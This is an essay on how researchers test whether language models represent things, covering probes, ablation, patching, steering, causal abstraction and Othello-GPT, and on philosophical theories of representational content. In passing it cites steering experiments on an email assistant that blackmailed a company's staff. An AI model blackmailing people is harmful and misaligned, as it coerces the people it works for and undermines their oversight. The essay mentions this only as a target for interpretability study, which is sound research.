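Here z is the feature (whether the subject is singular or plural) and R is the pattern of activations. H(z) is the uncertainty about the feature before anyone looks at R, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty afterwards. If half of the test sentences have plural subjects, H(z) is 1 bit. If someone can use the activations to guess whether the subject is singular or plural with 90% accuracy on both kinds of sentence, the remaining uncertainty is at most about 0.47 bits, so the activations carry at least about 0.53 bits of information about the feature. The measure is symmetrical, so smoke and fire carry the same amount of information about each other. This is one reason why information alone can't make one thing stand for another.

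Researchers usually do the guessing with a probe, a small classifier. They run the model on many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the subject's number from them. Then they test it on new sentences. In the example, the interesting word to probe is "cabinet", because it is the last word before the verb and is itself singular. The subject and the decoy also need to vary in number independently across the training sentences. If they always matched, the probe might learn to detect the decoy's number instead of the subject's.

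Something similar seems to have happened with probes for truth. Yetman recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes that could distinguish true statements from false ones well. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance.

Probes should also be simple, because a powerful probe could do its own processing and find information that the rest of the network can't use. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but Baker and colleagues note that the brain has to process those signals further before it can use that information. Yetman compares a simple probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, so can you. Many researchers therefore use linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. When a linear probe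 fails, though, the information may still be encoded nonlinearly.

Even a perfectly accurate probe wouldn't show that the model uses the subject's number, because the probe isn't part of the model. That information might be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on the choice of verb.

### Changing the number

To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the verb changes. They can do this in several ways, which provide different evidence.

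In ablation, a researcher removes part of a model's activity, for example by setting some activations to zero or, more selectively, by erasing only the differences between singular and plural sentences. If the model then stops choosing the right verb, it depended on what the researcher removed. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, which directly impaired its subject–verb agreement. This is good evidence of dependence, but a model that has lost the subject's number might choose either verb, so ablation doesn't test whether a particular state stands for "plural" rather than "singular".

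Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and saves the activations from one place in the network. They then run it on "The keys to the cabinet" and overwrite the activations in that place with the saved ones. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", even though its input still contains "keys", the patched activations carried information about the subject's number that the model used to choose the verb. Repeating this at other layers and words helps trace how that information gets from the subject to the verb. The two sentences should differ as little as possible, because the patch transfers every difference between the runs at that place.

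Steering, the method used in the blackmail experiments, would add a "plural" direction to the activations. Researchers could find this direction much as they found the emotion patterns, by subtracting the average activations for singular subjects from the average for plural ones. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists this kind of calculation as one of three ways to find a direction. Adding the direction while the model processes a sentence about a single key should make "are" more likely. Because the direction comes from many sentences, steering tests whether the model encodes number the same way across them, which a single patch can't test.

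The same methods work for content that has less to do with grammar. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the pattern at ten times its original value, the model identified itself as the bridge. Amplifying a "brain sciences" pattern changed the model's choice of most interesting science from physics to neuroscience.

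These results are evidence of representation because the change in behaviour fits the supposed content. If erasing a "number" pattern only made the model worse at telling dogs from horses, the pattern would still affect behaviour, but we would have no reason to say the model used it to represent number.

### Interventions that do too much or too little

An intervention that damages a model broadly can produce a misleading positive result. Suppose an ablation cuts a model's accuracy on verb agreement from 95% to 55%. If its accuracy on everything else also collapses, general damage could explain the drop, so the result doesn't show that the ablated state had a specific role in verb agreement.

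A more precise intervention can have a milder version of the same problem, because one pattern of activations may carry information about several features. Erasing grammatical number, for example, might also erase tense. Harding's control condition therefore requires that probes for other features give roughly the same outputs after the intervention as before. If the probe for tense no longer works, the two features may share a vehicle, and the researcher can't attribute the change in behaviour to number alone.

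The size of a change matters too. Zeroing an activation, or multiplying it by ten, may put the network into a state that no input would ever produce. Its behaviour in that state may have little to do with how it normally works, which weakens the Golden Gate Bridge result as evidence. Patching is safer in this respect. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that the copied values are always ones that the network reaches on some actual input. However, patching combines values from two runs, and that combination can still be one that no input would produce.

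An intervention can also miss a real cause. Yetman imagines a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Preventing only one would not have saved the house. Likewise, if two parts of a network both carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural, ablating one may change nothing. Yetman suggests rerunning the model and testing each part in turn, but this wouldn't distinguish two redundant causes from two irrelevant parts, so the researcher also has to ablate both together.

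### Getting the number wrong

Suppose the model writes "The keys to the cabinet is". Millière and Buckner describe how to check whether misrepresentation caused a mistake like this. The researcher applies the probe to the activations from that run. If the probe classifies them as singular, the internal value was wrong in the same way as the verb. The researcher then shifts the activations towards plural, while disturbing other information as little as possible. If the model now writes "are", this is some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject's number and that this caused the wrong verb.

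Correcting the output isn't enough by itself, because a strong push towards plural would probably produce "are" whatever had caused the mistake. If the probe had classified the activations as plural all along, the mistake would more likely have arisen between determining the number and choosing the verb.

The possibility of error matters because it is hard to see how a state could be about something if it could never be wrong about it. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies normally cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee" and would never be mistaken. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also arises for grammar. If a plural decoy sometimes activates the model's "plural" pattern, someone could say the pattern correctly represents "plural subject or plural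 decoy".

Correlation alone can't show that a state misrepresents something. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. The person reaches left for things on their right, yet their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. Saying that it misrepresents where things are requires a standard for what its states are supposed to track. Many philosophers derive this standard from the state's function, which for a neural network might come from its training. Millière and Buckner accept that the error test presupposes such a standard and can't supply one.

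It seems better to require that a representation be capable of error, though Yetman leaves this condition out. One reason Yetman gives is that accuracy alone doesn't explain success. A driver who lines up an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about all the other roads. These examples show that an error need not affect behaviour, but they don't show that something incapable of error could be a representation. The highway driver's map is wrong about the side streets even if nobody ever notices. Yetman's other reason is that knowledge is a representational state, and nobody can know something false. But a belief that counts as knowledge is still the kind of state that can be false.

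### Matching a network to an algorithm

Many computations have more intermediate steps than choosing a verb, and researchers would like to test a hypothesis about all of the steps together. Causal abstraction is a way to make such hypotheses precise. A network implements an algorithm if one can match the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables in such a way that changing a state has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues write the requirement as:

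τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network after an intervention i, and H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention ω(i). "Run" gives all the values that result from running either one, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

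The example is a small network that takes two pairs of binary digits and answers yes if the digits match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The proposed algorithm compares the digits within each pair, then compares the two results.

In the network, two units handle the first pair. If the digits are a and b, one unit holds a − b and the other holds b − a, with any negative number replaced by 0. Both units hold 0 exactly when the digits match. Another two units do the same for the second pair. To test the algorithm, one can copy values between runs, as with the network that added three numbers. This is activation patching under the name of an interchange intervention:

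1. Run the network on 0, 0, 1, 1. Both pairs match, so the answer is yes. The units for the first pair hold 0 and 0.
2. Run it on 0, 1, 1, 0. Neither pair matches, so the answer is yes again. The units for the first pair now hold 0 and 1.
3. Run it on 0, 0, 1, 1 once more, but overwrite the units for the first pair with 0 and 1.

According to the algorithm, the last run combines a first pair that doesn't match with a second pair that does, so the answer should be no, and the network does answer no. Both original runs ended in yes, so the swap must have transferred the result of one comparison rather than a finished answer.

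Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that a network can get every ordinary input right and still score poorly, because it may reach its answers differently from the algorithm.

Even with a perfect score, more than one algorithm can fit. Geiger and colleagues describe a second algorithm for the same task, which compares the first pair, then works out the final answer directly from all four digits without comparing the second pair separately. But the first comparison and the final answer together determine the second comparison, so one can translate between the two algorithms without losing information. So the steps a system goes through depend partly on how one divides it into variables.

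### Can any network implement any algorithm?

Philosophers of computation have faced a more serious version of this problem. An early proposal was that a physical system implements a program if its states can be mapped onto the program's states so that the transitions correspond. Many philosophers were convinced by a series of "triviality arguments" that this condition was too easy to satisfy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for neural networks. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some setting of its activations that would produce it. It also assumes that the possible inputs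 can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can, and that the algorithm's steps can be fitted, in order, to the network's layers.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from them and assign it whatever intermediate value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the mapping can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The researcher then credits the network with computation that the mapping performs.

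Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such mappings in practice. They used a version of the pair-matching task with lists of numbers in place of single digits. When they allowed only linear mappings, interchange intervention accuracy dropped substantially at the network's third layer. With more powerful non-linear mappings, it was close to perfect at every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for untrained networks with random weights.

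They found the same with Pythia, a family of language models. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines whether the names recur in the same order, then uses the result to pick a name. Non-linear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. They also matched it to the smaller trained models, which never learned the task.

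A high interchange intervention accuracy means little unless the mapping is restricted. One option is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training along with the model's own performance, as one would hope. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Growing evidence also suggests that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear interpretation of their Pythia results but admit that they can't formally justify it. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it.

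A more promising reply is to test whether the mapping generalises. Sutter and colleagues' mapping had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data, so it had apparently learned about particular names rather than their order. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the choice of mapping should be considered together with generalisation and prediction. Millière and Buckner add that even an imperfect match between a network and an algorithm can help explain behaviour if it predicts how the network will respond to new inputs and interventions.

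This only partly solves the problem, because someone still has to decide how different the new cases should be. The mapping had worked well on new sentences as long as the names were familiar. For "The keys to the cabinet", a reasonable standard is that a direction found with keys and cabinets also changes the verb in sentences about dogs and gardens.

### A model that learned Othello

Othello-GPT is a classic example of these methods. Li and colleagues (2023) trained it on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello, each a list of moves such as "A4, E6, B3". They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board. At its best, the model chose legal moves 99.99% of the time.

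The researchers first tried to read the state of the board from the model's activations by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then trained probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or empty, and linear ones worked. The model predicts moves for both players, so it makes sense for it to track the board this way. A powerful enough non-linear probe could presumably have read either version, so the restriction to linear probes helped to show which one the model uses.

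Nanda and colleagues then used steering to test whether the model uses this representation. They flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a direction to the activations, without changing the list of moves. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. They also found that late in a game, the model often computes its next move before it computes the board, probably because almost every empty square is a legal move by then.

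The flipped squares remain good evidence that the model represents the Othello board, but a network can represent something without having a single procedure for working it out or acting on it. According to later research, which Millière and Buckner summarise, the model seems to have learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent local rules that sometimes conflict but together produce a reliable prediction. There is also no evidence that it plans by playing out possible future moves.

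### Looking things up

Yetman uses Othello-GPT to argue against the view that language models merely look things up. Block's imaginary conversation machine was designed as a look-up table, and some critics similarly describe real language models as systems that memorise patterns in their training text and reproduce them.

A look-up table can only return what is already in it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. A model that succeeds on cases unlike any in its training must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers, and Yetman thinks processing representations is the only serious alternative. Li and colleagues retrained Othello-GPT on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, many of which contained sequences it could not have memorised.

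Patel and Pavlick (2022) provide further evidence from a study of colour. They gave a language model sixty examples pairing colour names with numerical codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model had to name colours from another. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired names and codes at random. The model might have memorised the standard codes in training, so they also systematically changed all the pairings while preserving the relations between the colours. The model then scored 36%.

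One objection is that a table need not require an exact match. Yetman describes a translation program that sorts English words by the pairs of letters they contain. Given "kitty", a word new to it, the program groups it with "kitten" and translates it as *chaton*. Yetman replies that these groups are themselves learned representations, so the program isn't an alternative to the representational view. This is fair, but it shows how little the view requires. The program represents spelling and nothing about cats, so it would probably translate "mitten" as *chaton* too.

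Yetman accepts that models sometimes look things up, and that success on new cases doesn't prove that a system uses representations. Suppose Maha collects her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every street, or followed a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to lead there. The colour study has this weakness because it relies only on the model's answers. The evidence that Othello-GPT uses representations is stronger because researchers also decoded the state of each square from its activations, and changed its moves by flipping those states.

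## How training can determine what a representation is about

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past its eyes. In the wild it usually catches a fly this way, but it will also snap at an air-gun pellet. A state of the frog's brain links seeing the object to snapping at it. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, considers whether this state represents a fly, food, or merely a small, dark, moving thing. The state carries information about all three, and the frog uses it to catch all three, so we can't determine which one it represents from the information it carries or how the frog uses it.

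A pattern of activations that occurs when a language model processes "Warsaw" might represent the city, or only the word and the other words that tend to appear near it. According to teleological theories of content, the answer depends on how the model was trained, because a state is about whatever evolution, learning or training shaped it to track.

### Flies, food and small dark things

These theories rely on the biological notion of a function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains with the heart. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured them for the pumping, so pumping is their function. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can no longer pump. In the same way, a frog's brain state might have the function of occurring when there is a fly but occur when there is only a pellet,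 in which case the frog has misrepresented the pellet. This is how teleological theories answer the disjunction problem.

Bergman states a basic version of the theory. Roughly, a state R has the content p if it meets two conditions:

- in the past, R's occurring when p was true helped the mechanism that produces R to survive and spread, so R is supposed to occur only when p is true;
- the same rule gives a different condition for each of the other states the mechanism can produce.

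The second condition keeps irrelevant background conditions out of a representation's content. Frogs needed oxygen for every successful catch, but they needed it equally whether the fly was on the left or the right, and those two positions go with different states.

This version excludes pellets, because catching them never helped a frog. But "fly", "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" all meet both conditions, since ancestral frogs tracked small, dark, moving things to catch flies, and they caught flies for food.

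The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's state represents food. She looks at the system that uses the state, here the one that catches prey, which helped frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion. It has never responded to nutritional value, so evolution can't have favoured it for doing so, and Neander concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake on Millikan's view, but on Neander's it saw correctly and was unlucky. An example of a mistake on Neander's view would be a brain-damaged frog snapping at the experimenter's hand.

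Both proposals have trouble ruling out other contents. Infected flies did frogs no good, so Millikan's reasoning seems to imply that the frog's representation is about "food that is not infected", with further conditions for everything else that could make food bad for the frog. Neander's seems to imply that it is about the pattern of light on the retina, since the visual system responds to that too. She replies that the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. Bergman notes that many critics think this reply fails.

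*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) allows functions to come from more kinds of history: natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome having helped the system itself persist. If a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whatever evolution contributed.

This wider range matters for AI because, as Landau and Keren point out, language models didn't evolve, so a theory based only on evolutionary history can't easily explain what their states represent. Training strengthens whatever internal arrangements reduce a network's errors. Although this doesn't involve breeding rival networks, it is close enough to learning from feedback for Shea's account to apply.

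### An octopus on the telegraph line

Pretraining data is almost entirely text, which may limit what a model can learn to represent from it. Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning.

They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts sending one of the islanders the kind of replies the other would have sent. When the islander mentions coconuts, the octopus replies suitably, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with one. They argue that a language model trained on text is in the same position.

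Bender and Koller's conclusion depends heavily on how they define meaning. As *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains, they take meaning to be the link between a linguistic form and what the speaker intends to communicate. A system that receives only forms therefore fails to understand by definition. They also predict that more complicated questions would expose the octopus, as Guerzhoy summarises in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024). This prediction has held up poorly, since language models now answer very hard questions about things that they have encountered only in text. But someone who accepts the definition could say that the octopus is merely a better mimic than expected.

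*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) replies that "understanding" covers more than one thing. Text is obviously enough for learning structure, such as how concepts relate to one another, but not for learning to paint a wall. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that a simple linear transformation can line up a text model's activations with an image model's. Like the other similarities between such models, this suggests that text preserves much of the world's structure, but a text model's states might still be about the text rather than the world.

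One could also argue that the octopus has indirect contact with coconuts. Its internal states correlate with the signal for "coconut", and that signal correlates with coconuts. But the second correlation is weak, because people often talk about things that are absent, long gone or fictional.

### When a match with the world counts

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, looks for a way round the octopus argument that doesn't need direct contact with the world. The idea is that a system can represent something by having the same structure, as a map does. A structural correspondence is a way of pairing internal states with things outside so that relations carry over:

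if state a bears relation R to state b, then f(a) bears relation S to f(b)

Here f pairs each state with a thing. The two relations can be of different kinds. For example, a rat's hippocampus contains "place cells", each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, so excitation between cells (R) corresponds to nearness between places (S). According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this correspondence to find the shortest way to a goal.

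Researchers have found such correspondences in language models too. Abdou and colleagues (2021) showed that words for similar colours produce similar activations, though the match with human colour perception was modest. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in activation space along which historical events fall roughly in date order.

But structural correspondences are very common, and many are accidental. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. A correspondence can also be a by-product. Perhaps a model's states match the statistics of colour words, and match the colours only because the statistics do. Williams therefore follows Shea in requiring that the system exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions:

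- causal sensitivity: the relations between the internal states affect what the system does next;
- success relevance: how well the system performs its task depends on how closely those relations match the ones outside.

Causal sensitivity resembles the use condition but applies to relations between states. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and those differences might match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Success relevance excludes the asteroids because a closer match with them would not help a frog catch more flies.

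For causal sensitivity, Williams relies mainly on a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) of how language models name capital cities. They gave the models a prompt that asked for the capital of France, answered "Paris", and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the network added a particular vector (a list of numbers, one for each activation) to its activations. Without this addition, the model would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw".

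The researchers then extracted this vector, which we can call c, and added it while the model was processing other countries. It often had the matching effect:

- Poland + c → Warsaw
- China + c → Beijing
- Somalia + c → Mogadishu

So the same step took the model from many countries to their capitals, but it didn't always work. Often the right city moved up the model's ranking of possible next words without reaching the top, and in 37% of cases the intervention had no effect. The failure rate was lower for some other tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense.

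These results show that the added vector affects the answer. Williams needs the slightly stronger claim that the model responds to a relation between states. He suggests that the model works out the offset from "France" to "Paris" and applies the same offset to "Poland", though he admits that this is speculative. Merullo and colleagues didn't establish it. Even if it is right, one would have to test other relations, such as closeness in activation space, separately.

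### If Poland moved its capital

Success relevance is harder to test because one must first know the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Hardly anyone has heard the news, and nobody has retrained the model, so it still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland.

If the model's task is to name the capital, "Warsaw" is now wrong. But if its task is to predict how people would continue the text, "Warsaw" is still right, because most people would write the same. The model's activations and output are identical in either case, so whether it has succeeded depends on the standard used to judge it. Williams, following Shea, takes that standard from the model's training.

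In pretraining, the standard is the text itself. The usual measure of error for a single prediction is:

loss = −ln P(the token that actually came next)

Suppose the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90 and "Kraków" 0.02 (invented figures, treating each name as one token). If the training text continues with "Warsaw", the loss is about 0.11. If the writer was mistaken and the text continues with "Kraków", the loss is about 3.9, and training adjusts the weights to make "Kraków" more probable, even though Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Pretraining usually favours true answers, but only because people often write true things. Williams concludes that the task of a model with no further training is to produce probable text.

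In training on human feedback, by contrast, people compare pairs of responses, often under instructions to prefer those that are helpful, honest and harmless. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters reject false answers because they are false, truth is part of why the language model answers as it does, and by that standard "Warsaw" would be wrong after the move.

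One objection to this step is that raters can reward only what they believe. In Williams's example, the raters wouldn't have heard the news either, and would have gone on preferring "Warsaw". So perhaps human feedback gives a model the task of agreeing with raters, or of scoring well with the reward model, since that score directly drives the changes in its weights. The frog example raised the same problem. The model scores well by agreeing with people, and it often agrees with people by being right. One reply is that feedback matched the truth often enough to explain why the model's habits took hold, just as frogs caught flies often enough despite the occasional pellet. That seems plausible for capital cities, which raters can look up, but less so for subjects on which most raters are mistaken.

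The order of training is also a problem. Training on feedback adjusts a network that pretraining has already built, so it may barely change the step from countries to capitals. Even if the whole system now has the task of answering truthfully, it isn't obvious that this step has acquired a new function.

The pretraining standard does not exclude representations of the real world either, as Williams accepts. A model that has to continue an essay by someone bad at geography might start from the true capitals and then introduce the sort of mistake that person would make. It would then be representing the world to predict text. It might equally rely only on which words occur together, without representing which city is the capital.

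Williams proposes an experiment to decide between these possibilities, using cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, people may mention Australia and Nigeria more often alongside Sydney and Lagos than alongside their capitals, Canberra and Abuja. Researchers would adjust a model's activations to match the real country–capital pairs more closely, then separately adjust them to match the common word pairs. The change that improved performance more would indicate which correspondence the model exploits. Performance here means giving probable continuations for a purely pretrained model, and giving true answers for a model trained on human feedback.

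Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to doing this. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct location. Pushing them away made the models much less accurate at identifying a city's country, while pushing them towards it helped only slightly. Williams thinks the researchers should have scored the models on probable answers rather than true ones, because both had only been pretrained. Williams also notes that they didn't compare the effect with that of changing how well the activations matched word statistics.

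All of this concerns models that deal only in text. Williams sets aside systems that act on the world, such as a language model that directs a robot to fetch a sponge and wipe up a spill. If developers train such a system partly on whether the spill is gone, they don't need a rater's opinion to connect its success to the world.

### Networks without a training history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of himself who comes into existence by accident, in the usual telling when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell them apart. But on a teleological theory, Swampman has no beliefs about anything, because he has no history and so nothing in his head has a function. Many people think this is absurd enough to refute the theory.

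Fred Dretske, who defended a theory of this kind, answered with a thought experiment in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel level. He argued that the gauge isn't broken, because nobody made it to measure fuel or anything else. Millikan and others add that a theory of content is meant to discover what beliefs really are, as chemists discovered that water is H2O, and that intuitions about bizarre cases are a poor guide to that.

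Shea accepts part of the conclusion, arguing that it is correct for simple systems. He imagines two machines that came into existence by accident. Catcher reliably reaches out and catches moving objects. Misser reliably reaches slightly too far to one side, so that objects glance off its hand. If success is simply whatever a machine reliably does, Misser succeeds every time an object bounces off and would fail if it caught one, even though it is natural to say that Misser gets things wrong. Suppose that a random fault then turns Catcher into Misser. Without a history, nothing determines whether it has started to fail at its old task or to succeed at a new one. We ascribe content to explain success and failure, so there is nothing yet for content to explain.

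On Shea's view, an accidental system lacks functions only until it starts to learn from feedback or to benefit from what it does, which needn't take long. He also limits the claim to simple systems and leaves open that a swamp human could have genuine thoughts from the start. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* concedes that we can usefully describe Swampman as thinking about Davidson's house, because his brain happens to match it, much as a hiker could use a rock that happened to have the same layout as a floor plan.

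Nearly every neural network that people use is a copy, because companies copy a trained model's weights onto many machines. Unlike Swampman, who resembles Davidson by coincidence, a copied network has its weights because training produced them in the original. Its states should therefore keep their functions, as a frog's states do when the frog inherits them from its ancestors. If an engineer sets a small network's weights by hand, its states can get their functions from that history instead, since Shea also allows functions to come from deliberate design.

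The true equivalent of Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. A model run from that file would also answer "Warsaw". If its weights stayed fixed, it could not learn from feedback, but it might still acquire functions if a company kept it running because its answers were good.

Every probe and every intervention would give the same results on this network as on the trained one. So if content depends on history, nobody can establish what a state represents by examining the network alone. Jerry Fodor and others have argued that science should classify things by what they can cause, which would make such a difference in content irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that biology classifies by history all the time. A failed kidney is still a kidney, although it can't do what kidneys do. (Dretske went further and argued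 that the content a state acquires through learning can help to explain behaviour.)

The accidental network also raises the question of how anything begins to represent. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleological theories don't explain this. Natural selection presupposes no representation, but it can give a state content only if other parts of the system already use that state to guide behaviour, and we still need to explain how a system first came to be organised that way. Wu doesn't think this refutes teleological theories as accounts of what fixes the content of a state that already represents something.

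Before a neural network is trained, its weights are random, yet each layer already passes its results to the next. If that wiring counts as "using" a state, the engineers supplied the organisation and training only gave it content. If it doesn't, a defender of the theory has to explain when during training the use begins. They could answer that it begins gradually. In one of the Pythia models, the network came to match a simple algorithm more closely as its performance improved during training, so there may be no first moment of use. Wu could still ask what is gradually increasing.

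### Content from people

Some philosophers think that what an AI system's representations are about depends on the people who make and use the system, rather than on its training. The 2026 conference paper *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that AI systems are artefacts, and that artefacts get their functions from the people who design, deploy or use them. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, however the company trained it. If Poland moved its capital, the chatbot would therefore be wrong to answer "Warsaw" when asked what the capital is.

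A difficulty is that nobody designed the network's internal states and, in most cases, nobody knows what they do. The paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming plates is the minerals' function because that is how they help the concrete survive. Likewise, a state inside a network has the function of carrying some piece of information if that is how it contributes to the job people use the system for.

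This theory suits researchers who want to know why a system does its present job well or badly. It is less suited to explaining behaviour that nobody wanted, such as an email assistant blackmailing a company's staff. Many of the states involved in the blackmail would still get content from ordinary work, such as reading mail. But a state that contributed only to blackmail would have no function on this theory, and so no content, because no company would deploy the assistant for that purpose. That is the state people would most want to interpret. A theory based on training does better here only if training rewarded the behaviour.

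Another proposal is that AI systems inherit reference from human speakers. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a fictional bank whose neural network, SmartCredit, gives a loan applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The programmers trained SmartCredit to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, and it is natural to think that its scores are about credit because the assessors' scores were. The arithmetic can't be the reason, because the same untrained network could have ended up rating people's politics if the programmers had used different data.

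Cappelen and Dever adapt an idea from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People can refer to Aristotle while knowing almost nothing about him, because they learned the name from others in a chain that leads back to him. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises that all of a language model's training material comes from people. So a chain also connects the octopus to coconuts, through islanders who have eaten them.

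In Kripke's account, however, someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, so a parrot that repeats "Aristotle" doesn't join the chain. Whether a language model has such intentions is part of the dispute. Cappelen and Dever think that existing theories are too closely tied to human beings, and they try to remove the requirements that only people could meet. Even if they succeed, inheritance works best for a model's words, because people used them first. The model's activations have no earlier users, so some further account is needed of what they are about.

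### Causes that always came together

Evolution and training can also leave it unsettled what a representation is about when two things always occurred together. Fodor's example was a frog in a pond where all the small, dark, moving things were flies. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small dark things, so he concluded that selection couldn't favour "fly" over "small dark thing". The usual reply is that selection depends on which property produced the benefit. A heart's pumping and thumping always occur together, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This reply works when one of the two properties did nothing useful. In the frog's case both helped, because darkness and motion triggered the snap and nutrition made it worthwhile.

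Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates the choice. These imaginary animals are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy it, so each morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Neander's theory implies that the state represents red, as Pietroski thinks it does.

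The network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs is a real case of the same kind. Suppose that every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, and that training strengthened an internal state that responds to snow because the state led to the correct label, "wolf". Neander's reasoning implies that the state represents snow, whereas Millikan's implies that it represents a wolf, since later layers used it successfully only when there was one. If the network then labels a husky in snow "wolf", it has represented the snow correctly and drawn a wrong conclusion from it on Neander's account, but has misrepresented the husky as a wolf on Millikan's.

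Researchers could show the network a wolf on grass to find out what the state responds to, and that may be all an engineer needs to repair the network. But the result wouldn't settle the disagreement about what the state represents, because Millikan accepts that what causes a representation can differ from what it represents.

Bergman thinks that in cases like the frog's, the content is indeterminate. He compares this with vagueness. The word "tall" is meaningful even though no exact height separates tall people from the rest. He also argues that philosophers can't agree on which answer a good theory should give for the frog, and that the best explanation is that no single answer is correct. Disagreement alone would be weak evidence, since people disagree about plenty of questions that have answers, but it counts for more here because the two sides largely agree about the frog's brain and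 its evolution.

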